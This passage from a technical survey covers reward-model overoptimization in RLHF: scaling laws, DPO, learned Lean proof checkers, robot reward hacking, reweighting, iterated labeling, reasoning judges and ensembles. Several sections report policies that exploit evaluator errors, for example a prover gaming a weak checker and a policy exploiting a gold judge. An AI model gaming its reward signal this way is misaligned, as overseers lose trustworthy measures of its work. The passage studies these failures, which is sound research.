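Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. That doesn't make it safer, because changes unrelated to quality can also increase KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy opens one response in 1,000 with "Certainly", and a trained policy opens every response that way but is otherwise identical. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log 1,000 = 6.9 nats, more than the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000, even if the responses are no better or worse.

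When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the scores at first, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

### Why independent Gaussian noise cannot explain the fall

If the true reward and the error are independent and both normal, the average true reward rises in proportion to the proxy score, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula with zero covariance. It never falls, so this kind of error alone cannot produce the curves.

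Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of response quality can bring the average true reward back down to its starting level. Under best-of-n, independent errors cannot push it below that level, because a response with a higher true reward is always at least as likely to get a high score.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps. They did not test this explanation separately. It would fit the finding that larger proxies have a smaller b, since they may generalize better to unfamiliar responses.

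### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. The optimum of KL-penalized training satisfies r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the reward model's loss cancels the constant and leaves a loss for the policy itself:

−log sigmoid(τ log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − τ log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

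In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such methods also overoptimize. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, that replace −log sigmoid with another function. They ran each method with seven values of τ, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

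Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When τ was small, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all with IPO.

The logarithmic formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the data don't single out the logarithmic formula.

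These methods never score new responses during training, so the policy cannot search for responses that a reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues instead point out that the training problem is underconstrained, because the loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset and does not determine how the policy distributes the rest of its probability. GPT-4 is another stand-in for human judgment, so its biases could affect where the win rates peak.

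The formula r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) also turns the policy into a reward model, and its accuracy on preference pairs is easy to measure. Among models of the same size, that accuracy had no clear relationship with the win rate.

### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but during training the reward model scores the policy's own responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured accuracy on both. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward and Pythia-2.8B as the initial policy, and trained five reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback. The training sets differed in how many prompts had a pair of the policy's own responses instead of the dataset's pair. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

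| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on dataset responses | Accuracy on the initial policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |

The reward model in the last row has the highest accuracy of the five on the dataset, which is the usual test, and the lowest on the responses it would have to score in training. Its two accuracies differed by 17.5 points before any optimization. In the training runs that followed, reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises.

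Accuracy on the policy's responses still doesn't predict how well training will go. For the exact KL-penalized optimum, the covariance identity implies that the mean proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores. Training is therefore slow when a reward model gives all likely responses nearly the same score, even if it ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues proved a similar result for policy-gradient training. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model by compressing the differences between the true rewards, and training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass over the prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with score variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the compressed one, which was built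 to be perfectly accurate.

Both measurements in the table describe the policy before training. Finding out how the accuracy changes later requires checking the policy's responses during training.

### Learned proof checkers against exact verdicts

Formal mathematics makes such checks possible. The program Lean verifies proofs written in its formal language without relying on anyone's judgment, but it can be slow. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) needed about 420 seconds to check the 1,024 proofs in each step of their prover's training, so they trained neural networks on up to 4.84 million labeled programs to predict whether Lean would accept a proof.

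The study compared three evaluators. ModernBERT, with 395 million parameters, classifies a proof in one pass. A language model with 8 billion parameters also takes one pass and answers with a single word. The third, a "cascade", sends the proofs accepted by an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind to a second model with 4 billion parameters. The second model writes out the messages it predicts Lean would produce, and the cascade accepts a proof only if neither model finds it invalid.

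Each evaluator supplied rewards for a separate training run of the same prover, which also has 8 billion parameters. Lean checked proofs in parallel, and its result replaced the evaluator's prediction whenever it finished in time, as it did for about 43% of proofs in the cascade's run. The evaluators did not change during training. Milikic and colleagues later used Lean to check the proofs from three training steps.

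| Evaluator | Step | Accuracy | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 25 | 87.9% | 17.8% |
| | 125 | 81.9% | 25.7% |
| | 250 | 81.7% | 28.9% |
| One-word model | 25 | 81.1% | 37.0% |
| | 125 | 68.0% | 56.9% |
| | 250 | 59.6% | 74.1% |
| ModernBERT | 25 | 58.2% | 87.6% |
| | 125 | 29.0% | 99.3% |
| | 250 | 33.7% | 99.6% |

On a benchmark of 68,932 proofs from other provers, the accuracies were 87.8%, 83.1% and 58.6%. These were within about two points of the accuracies at step 25, but they did not predict the accuracies at step 250. The one-word model started seven points behind the cascade and ended 22 points behind.

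The errors also affected what the provers learned. Before this training, the prover solved 53.8% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of 488 formalized math problems, on its first attempt. After about 170 steps, it solved 62.4% when trained with Lean alone, 62.2% with the cascade, 57.6% with the one-word model and 48.4% with ModernBERT. With the cascade's predictions and no Lean verdicts, it solved 59.0%. Lean's exact verdicts therefore probably limited the damage in the other runs.

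Some of the lost accuracy could come from changes in the prover's proofs that would also occur under exact rewards. But training with ModernBERT made the prover worse, which those changes would not explain. This suggests that the prover learned to exploit that evaluator's errors. The table covers all proofs, including those whose rewards came from Lean, so it doesn't give the error rate among predicted rewards. Each evaluator's accuracy over time comes from a single run.

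### Errors that grow while the true reward rises

The true reward can keep rising while a particular error becomes more common. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot arms to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores eight camera images of an attempt against a written instruction. The simulator recorded which drawers had moved, so the outcomes didn't depend on a learned judge. Attempts that opened the upper drawer instead counted as wrong-object failures.

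Each training run had 40 iterations of 126 attempts, and the evaluation used 512 attempts per policy. At the start, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. Over five runs with Robometer, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, so someone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer was working. But wrong-object failures also rose, by 10.9 points. Five runs that used the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6.

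The reward model's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. The model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, counting ties as half. For wrong-object failures alone, the rate was 54%, close to chance. But these made up only 17% of failures, and the rate for all others was 91%, so the overall rate was still 0.17 · 0.54 + 0.83 · 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

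The condition that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy also explains this result. Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so both outcomes became more common under optimization while attempts that achieved little became less common.

Luo and colleagues also used this reasoning to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube. They predicted that Robometer would make stacking the decoy more common in one of three arrangements. This error rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

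Policies trained in simulation made the same error in tests on a physical robot, with 120 trials per condition. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on task completion. Successes rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with task completion.

Stronger optimization produced the usual decline in performance. In another experiment, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen network. In two runs that optimized against Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. The same method reached 54 and 58 successes when it optimized task completion.

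To test the cause, the researchers returned the drawers that the instruction didn't name to their original positions in the simulator, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. Training on these scores raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. The reward model's weights had not changed, so the extra failures came from the score it gave for moving the wrong drawer. The evidence covers only two tasks.

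### How much of this is amortization error?

None of these curves isolates the loss from using one shared network. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels had no noise and the gold model had no time limit, which removes two of the error sources in the earlier example with the two proofs. If the target is the gold score, the whole difference between the proxy and gold scores counts as amortization error. If the target is instead the posterior mean given the 90,000 comparisons, the effect of limited data doesn't count. The improvement with more comparisons suggests that this effect can be large, but the curves don't show how much of the error it causes.

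The fall in gold score depends on the proxy's errors, but also on the optimizer and on which responses the policy can produce. The same proxy gives different gold-score curves under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. To measure the errors more directly, one could choose a set of responses from the optimized policy, collect many new gold labels for similar responses, and train a copy of the proxy on those labels alone. The difference between the two models' scores on the chosen set would estimate the proxy's error relative to the locally trained copy.

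The Lean study comes closer, because a program can separately compute an exact verdict for each proof. Even there, a small part of the error may have another source. The benchmark counts a proof as invalid if it proves a different theorem from the one requested, but the evaluators receive only the proof file, without a separate copy of the request. An evaluator of any size would lack information that the right answer depends on, like the encoder that isn't given the noise level.

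## Can extra computation or fresh labels repair a reward model?

In most of the experiments so far, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed. Developers can instead refit the reward model to the policy's current responses, or switch to an evaluator that uses more computation on each response.

### Why more of the same labels may not help

More labels on the first policy's responses reduce errors caused by scarce data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that even unlimited labels leave an error if no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces the human reward exactly.

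Let L₁(θ) be the average preference loss over pairs of responses from the first policy π₁, and L_t(θ) the average over pairs from the policy π_t at step t. Write θ° for the weights that minimize L₁ and θ* for the weights that minimize L_t. With enough labels on the first policy's responses, ordinary training approaches θ°. But at step t the reward model scores responses from π_t, for which θ* is the best fit, so

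L_t(θ°) ≥ L_t(θ*)

The two sides are typically equal only at the start, when the policy hasn't changed yet.

Suppose the true reward depends only on length and equals 2x − x²/2 for a response of x hundred words, so it peaks at 200 words. The reward model is a straight line, r = ax. The first policy writes responses of 50 or 150 words. The longer one is better by 1 point, annotators prefer it 73% of the time, and fitting the model to unlimited labels gives a = 1. A policy trained against this score writes longer and longer responses. Once its responses are 250 or 350 words long, the shorter one is better by 1 point and the best slope is −1. On these pairs the old slope has a loss of 1.04, compared with 0.58 for the best slope and 0.69 for random guessing.

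The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to represent the true reward. If it could, unlimited labels would make it accurate on every kind of response the first policy ever produces, and θ° would still be optimal later. Large reward models may come close to representing the true reward, and then scarce data would matter more than the limits of the model class.

### Reweighting the old labels

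Ackermann and colleagues estimate θ* without new labels. They multiply each old pair's loss by an importance weight

w = [π_t(chosen) / π₁(chosen)] · [π_t(rejected) / π₁(rejected)]

which says how much more often the current policy would produce that pair. The probability of the annotator's choice cancels because it depends only on the two responses. The weighted average of the old losses then has the expected value L_t(θ). Kelly and colleagues reweighted simulations near an observation for the same reason.

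Let θ̃ be the weights that minimize the reweighted loss on N pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_t(θ̃) − L_t(θ*) ≤ 4W·R_N + W·C·√((2/N) log(2/δ))

where W is the largest importance weight and C the largest possible loss on one pair. R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward model could fit random labels on N pairs. It approaches zero as N grows, typically like 1/√N, so doubling W takes about four times as many pairs to offset.

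W can be very large. Suppose 1% of the first policy's responses are long and the current policy writes only long ones. A pair of long responses then has a weight of 100 · 100 = 10,000, and a dataset of 90,000 pairs contains about nine such pairs. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term of the bound is 0.009 nats for W = 1 but about 90 nats for W = 10,000, which makes the bound useless.

For pairs from the current policy, the logarithm of the weight averages twice that policy's KL divergence from the first policy. If the divergence is 10 nats, a typical weight is about e²⁰, or 500 million. To keep the variance down, Ackermann and colleagues limit the ratios and raise them to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. This power turns a weight of 500 million into 1.02, so the reweighted loss is very close to the ordinary one.

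### What the correction gained

The clearest test of the theory uses a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, a reward model with only four hidden units, and full importance weights. Retraining the reward model after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled.

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples, and each time began measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the first one. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to supply the labels and evaluate the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model scored higher than the dataset's reference responses.

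| Task and policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Corrected, 2 stages | Corrected, 3 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

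Three stages raised the win rate by 9 to 28 points in summarization but by about 3 in chat. Only the first row averages several runs. In a separate summarization experiment, where GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The reweighting may account for little of this. In another run with Pythia 1B, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but PPO with the original reward model and the new KL reference reached 67.5%. About two thirds of the gain came from letting the policy move further in stages. The remaining 4 points are not much larger than the variation between runs. They could also come from retraining rather than from the weights, because a retrained reward model may have different errors. Powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates of 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend. A run with a power of 0, which makes all the weights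 equal, would show whether the weights matter.

### New labels each round

In iterated RLHF, developers ask people directly to compare the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model, train the policy again, and repeat. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that the first policy's responses mostly deserve low scores, so a reward model trained on them becomes unreliable at higher scores. It calls the iterated procedure effective but expensive and time-consuming.

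Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested fresh labels over four rounds, using a gold model in place of annotators. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the reward models 70 or 160 million. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, but a small amount remained after the fourth in every setting, and most methods improved little after the third.

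The formula from Gao and colleagues predicts a gain of b·d·log k from k rounds. The second round adds 0.69·b·d and the fourth only 0.29·b·d. The slowdown that Wolf and colleagues found fits this pattern, although each of their rounds was a full training run rather than a share of a fixed distance.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a mixture of the same size. Pooling probably helped because data were scarce. By the fourth round, it raises the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 4,000, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Pooling can also produce a poor fit. In the length example, pooling equal numbers of short and long pairs would give a slope of 0, which fits neither group. If such misfits had been the main problem, pooling would have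 helped less.

Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model. Restarting from the initial policy in each round was reliable but limited how far optimization could go.

### Unlabeled responses

Unlabeled responses from the current policy are easy to collect. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabeled data to transfer a reward model from a source domain with preference labels to a target domain without them. Its method, DIAL, adds a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' embeddings, which is the smallest average distance that points from one set would have to move to match the other. The language model inside the reward model learns to reduce this distance while also fitting the source labels. This should remove information that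 only distinguishes the domains from the embeddings, while preserving what predicts preferences.

Wu and Choudhury state the bound

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · Wasserstein distance

where the error is the average probability that the reward model gives to the worse response, and K is the most that a score can change per unit of distance. The bound needs a further assumption about people's preferences. Take the length example with r = x, and let the source pairs have 140 and 250 words and the target pairs 160 and 250. The true reward favors 250 words in the source pairs but 160 words in the target pairs. The error therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.71, while the bound allows at most 0.30. Unlabeled responses cannot show that the preference has reversed.

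DIAL works best when preferences carry over from the labeled domain to the new one. For legal questions translated from English into Korean, it raised accuracy from 60% to 68%, while a reward model trained on Korean labels reached 69%. With ten labeled safety examples and 130,000 unlabeled ones, average accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. DIAL was much less successful in transferring from short arguments to long student essays, where the rank correlation with the essay ratings rose from 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on essay labels. None of the tests covers a policy that changes during training, which shifts it toward responses that the reward model overrates.

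### Hidden states of the policy

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, its internal activations for a response, as input. The method, R2M, combines these states with the reward model's own representation of the text and gives the hidden states more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains the reward model's new attention layer and scoring head on these pairs. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the updates take little computation.

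With Llama 3 8B as the policy, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%, but replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered it to 25.4%. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, but updating only the scoring head on its own scores lowered it to 66.9%. The hidden states therefore seem to contain useful information.

But they don't contain new human judgments. If the reward model gives a flattering response the highest score, R2M trains it to prefer that response even more. Huang, Xia and colleagues report that accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% or 78.6% with R2M, depending on the policy. These pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the result doesn't show how accurate R2M was on the policy's own responses. Their theorem is also weak evidence, because it shows only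 that R2M's error has a smaller upper bound than the original reward model's, which doesn't guarantee that the error itself is smaller.

| Method | What it learns about the current policy | What it learns about human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Probabilities of the old responses | Nothing new |
| Iterated relabeling | New responses | New labels for them |
| DIAL | New responses, if used for this purpose | Nothing new |
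| R2M | New responses and hidden states | Nothing new |

### Evaluators that reason before scoring

Developers can let the evaluator compute for longer instead of changing the data. A generative reward model can reason longer, or it can judge the same case several times and average the scores or take a majority vote.

Averaging reduces random variation between samples but not the errors they share. If the samples are independent, a vote of five raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 68% on a comparison it usually gets right, but lowers it from 40% to 32% on one it usually gets wrong. Adding votes makes the result more likely to match the judge's most common answer.

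The effect of averaging scores on a policy depends on the method. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the winning response had an average true reward of 1.25. If the errors were entirely random variation between samples, averaging four scores per response would raise this to 1.58. If half of the error variance were shared by all scores of the same response, averaging four would raise it to 1.39, and averaging more could not raise it above 1.44. Plain policy-gradient training already averages over many scored responses, and its expected update depends only on each response's mean score. Averaging more scores per response therefore makes the training less noisy but doesn't change the expected update.

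Longer reasoning can also change the mean verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 8 billion parameters to reproduce scores from gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model that served as the gold judge. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with the gold judge |
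|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Each row uses nearly five times as many tokens as the one before, but the gain falls from 6.1 points to 3.4. Each judge was also trained on gold reasoning of the corresponding length, so the judges differ in training data as well as computation.

Training can raise a reward model's accuracy more than extra samples do. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on creative writing with a gold model's. For a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, while voting over 5 or 16 samples added only modest gains.

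In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) chose models that do little or no reasoning, because reranking and reinforcement learning need fast verdicts. They trained these models on a dataset of 2.5 million examples. Their 20-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 59.4% for the model it started from and 84.9% for GPT-5. JudgeBench counts a verdict only if it is right in both orders of the two responses.

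### Does the gain survive optimization?

Some results suggest that extra computation helps. *RRC* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with its ranking-based rewards improved as the generative reward model used more computation. Xu and colleagues found that policies trained with their evaluators as verifiers performed up to 14.1% better than policies trained with string matching. String matching needs a known answer, so this comparison is weak evidence about tasks without one.

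Liu, Yu and colleagues tested such tasks using three initial policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the judges didn't reason, the policies earned nearly the maximum score from the training judge, but their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. When the judges had learned from the gold judge's high-effort reasoning, the gold scores kept rising, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

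But when the researchers read the outputs of one of these policies, they found that it had raised its gold score by exploiting errors in the gold judge instead of doing what users asked. Changing the gold judge's instructions did not fix the problem. The policy, which started from an 8-billion-parameter model, also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on the public benchmark Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The AI judges evidently shared some errors, so their agreement is weak evidence of quality.

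Agreement on fixed data did not predict which judges would keep the gold score rising. Judges with 4 billion parameters had an agreement of 85.9 when they learned from the gold judge's reasoning and 85.1 when they learned only from its scores, but the gold score kept rising only with the judges that learned from the reasoning. A judge with 14 billion parameters that didn't reason, but received scoring guidelines written by the gold judge, had an agreement of 89.7, slightly higher than the best reasoning judge's. Policies trained with it still overoptimized.

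Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed data at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but verdict-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings, according to the gold model. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy peaked at an Elo rating of 961 with the verdict-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, that difference means the higher-rated policy would win about 71% of comparisons. By step 460, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with a reasoning judge that had received no special training. Some intermediate versions of the reasoning judge also trained better policies than later, more accurate ones.

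The two studies used different tasks and training algorithms, and Raychev and colleagues also trained their two kinds of judge with different objectives. One possible explanation is that policies score better with the gold model when the judge that trained them reaches its verdicts the same way the gold model does. In the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the gold judge reasoned and the judges that copied its reasoning did best, while in the study by Raychev and colleagues, the gold model gave only verdicts, as did the best judges. That second gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but nobody has established how well it judges stories from an optimized policy. A follow-up with a different AI judge was inconclusive, so the ranking may not hold for human readers.

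Reasoning judges also require a lot of computation. In the main experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, the judge ran for about 120 hours on 32 A100 processors, the same number used to train the policy.

### Reasoning compared with refinement

Letting a judge reason for longer resembles semi-amortized inference, but there is no equivalent of the ELBO to check whether each further step of reasoning brings the score closer to a careful human judgment.

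Let r_c be the judge's score after c tokens of reasoning, r_∞ the score at which it would settle, and v the careful human judgment. Then

r_c − v = (r_c − r_∞) + (r_∞ − v)

More computation can reduce r_c − r_∞ but not r_∞ − v. If these errors have opposite signs, more reasoning can make the total error larger. For example, if a quick score is 0.2 too high but the judge's score would converge to one that is 1 too low, more reasoning eventually increases the error. During optimization, the policy also moves toward responses for which r_∞ is too high.

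Extra reasoning therefore helps to the extent that it can establish the facts behind the human judgment. In the earlier example with two proofs, the trained reward model favored the correct one by 0.2 points, while experts given an afternoon favored it by 2.9. A judge that checked every line could find the error and close most of that difference, because the text determines whether the proof is correct. For two short stories, a judge can check the grammar and the plot, but those checks don't determine which story readers will enjoy more.

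Labels can include reasoning as well as verdicts. Labels with the gold judge's full reasoning helped the judges of Liu, Yu and colleagues match the gold judge. Human annotators could similarly write explanations, but these take longer to collect than choices and may not describe how the annotators actually decided.

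## Can a reward model's own uncertainty show where it is wrong?

If a reward model gave a reliable estimate of the error in each score, developers could discount the doubtful scores before a policy exploited them. Bayesian statistics gives the right amount to discount each score, but only when the prior and the noise are known.

### No expected disappointment in the ideal case

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyzed how the winner's curse in decision-making makes the chosen option turn out worse than estimated on average. If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a mean of zero, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 options, the excess is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

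Disappointment is common even when the choice is usually right. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised this average from 0.22.

Their remedy is to choose by posterior means. Let D be all the scores, v_i the true value of option i, and m_i = E[v_i | D] its posterior mean. If k is the option with the highest posterior mean, then D determines k, and

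E[v_k − m_k] = E[ E[v_k | D] − m_k ] = E[m_k − m_k] = 0

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out this proof and shows that choosing by posterior mean is also at least as good on average as choosing by raw score. The proof requires only that the choice depend on D alone, so it also covers a policy trained against posterior means, however strong the optimization. The average is over all the true rewards that the prior allows, so individual scores can still be wrong.

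Suppose the true values of 1,000 responses follow N(0, 1), and each score is the true value plus independent noise with variance 1. The exact posterior mean is then half the score. The highest score averages 4.58, so the posterior mean for that response averages 2.29, which is also its expected true value.

### How approximation breaks the guarantee

Suppose an approximation uses a noise variance of 1/3 instead of 1. It then multiplies each score by 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the ranking stays the same but the predicted value for the winner is too high.

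| Candidates | Highest score | Expected true value | Prediction with 0.75 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.44 | 1.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 5.16 | 1.72 |

The excess is always a quarter of the highest score, so it keeps growing with the number of candidates.

When some scores are noisier than others, ignoring the difference also leads to worse choices. Suppose half of the 1,000 scores have noise variance 1/3 and the other half have noise variance 3, so the correct factors are 0.75 and 0.25. Choosing by posterior mean gives a response worth about 2.6. Choosing by raw score nearly always gives a noisy response, which scores about 6.1 but is worth about 1.5.

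A wrong prior causes the same problem. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior means are almost equal to the raw scores, so the disappointment remains. Mudd et al. (2025) address this for online experiments, where companies often use the same data to pick a treatment and to estimate its effect. Their method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, which makes the results less sensitive to the choice of prior. The problem is harder for a reward model, because nobody knows how its errors will be distributed over the responses of a policy that doesn't exist yet.

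### Penalizing disagreement

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same purpose. If their scores for a response differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score (the worst case), and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

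| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 · variance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 from each | 3 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

The mean ranks A above B because of one model's error, while the two conservative rules rank B above A. All three rules rank C first because the models share the same error on C.

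A variance penalty is a rough substitute for the exact discount. With a N(0, 1) prior and noise variance s, the exact method subtracts a fraction s/(1 + s) of the score, so the discount grows with the score. For s = 3, it is 1.5 points on a score of 2 and 4.5 points on a score of 6. A penalty of λs subtracts the same amount from both scores.

Each reward model in an ensemble can also add a constant to all its scores for a prompt. These constants don't affect a ranking by the mean score, but if they differ between models, the minimum and the variance become meaningless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

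### How much overoptimization ensembles removed

Coste and colleagues followed the experiment of Gao and colleagues, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. The five members of each ensemble differed only in the random initialization of the output layer and the order of the training data. In the main experiments, each member had 44 million parameters. To imitate disagreement among annotators, they repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped.

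In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither conservative rule led to overoptimization, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it over 3,000 training steps and barely lowered the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold score significantly. Ensembles with four members did about as well as those with five.

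With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the ensemble's mean, but only by about 20% when the objective penalized the variance. Optimizing the mean had led the policy to responses on which the members disagreed.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Models in the same group of 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy was 71.4% at the largest size, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 responses.

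Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. A larger reward model compared the selected summaries with those of the initial policy. Selecting by the ensemble's mean score gave a win rate of 90.0% for ensembles with different pretraining and 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining. Single reward models averaged 85.3%.

Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training objective rose. This happened most with single reward models and often with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, it happened only for the smallest reward models. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, showed more overoptimization.

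### Why ensemble members share errors

Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained network start with the same internal features. If those features don't distinguish a confident answer from a correct one, changing the fine-tuning seed is unlikely to fix this in some members but not others. Different pretraining seeds lead to more varied features, but all the members in the experiment still had the same architecture, source of pretraining text and preference labels.

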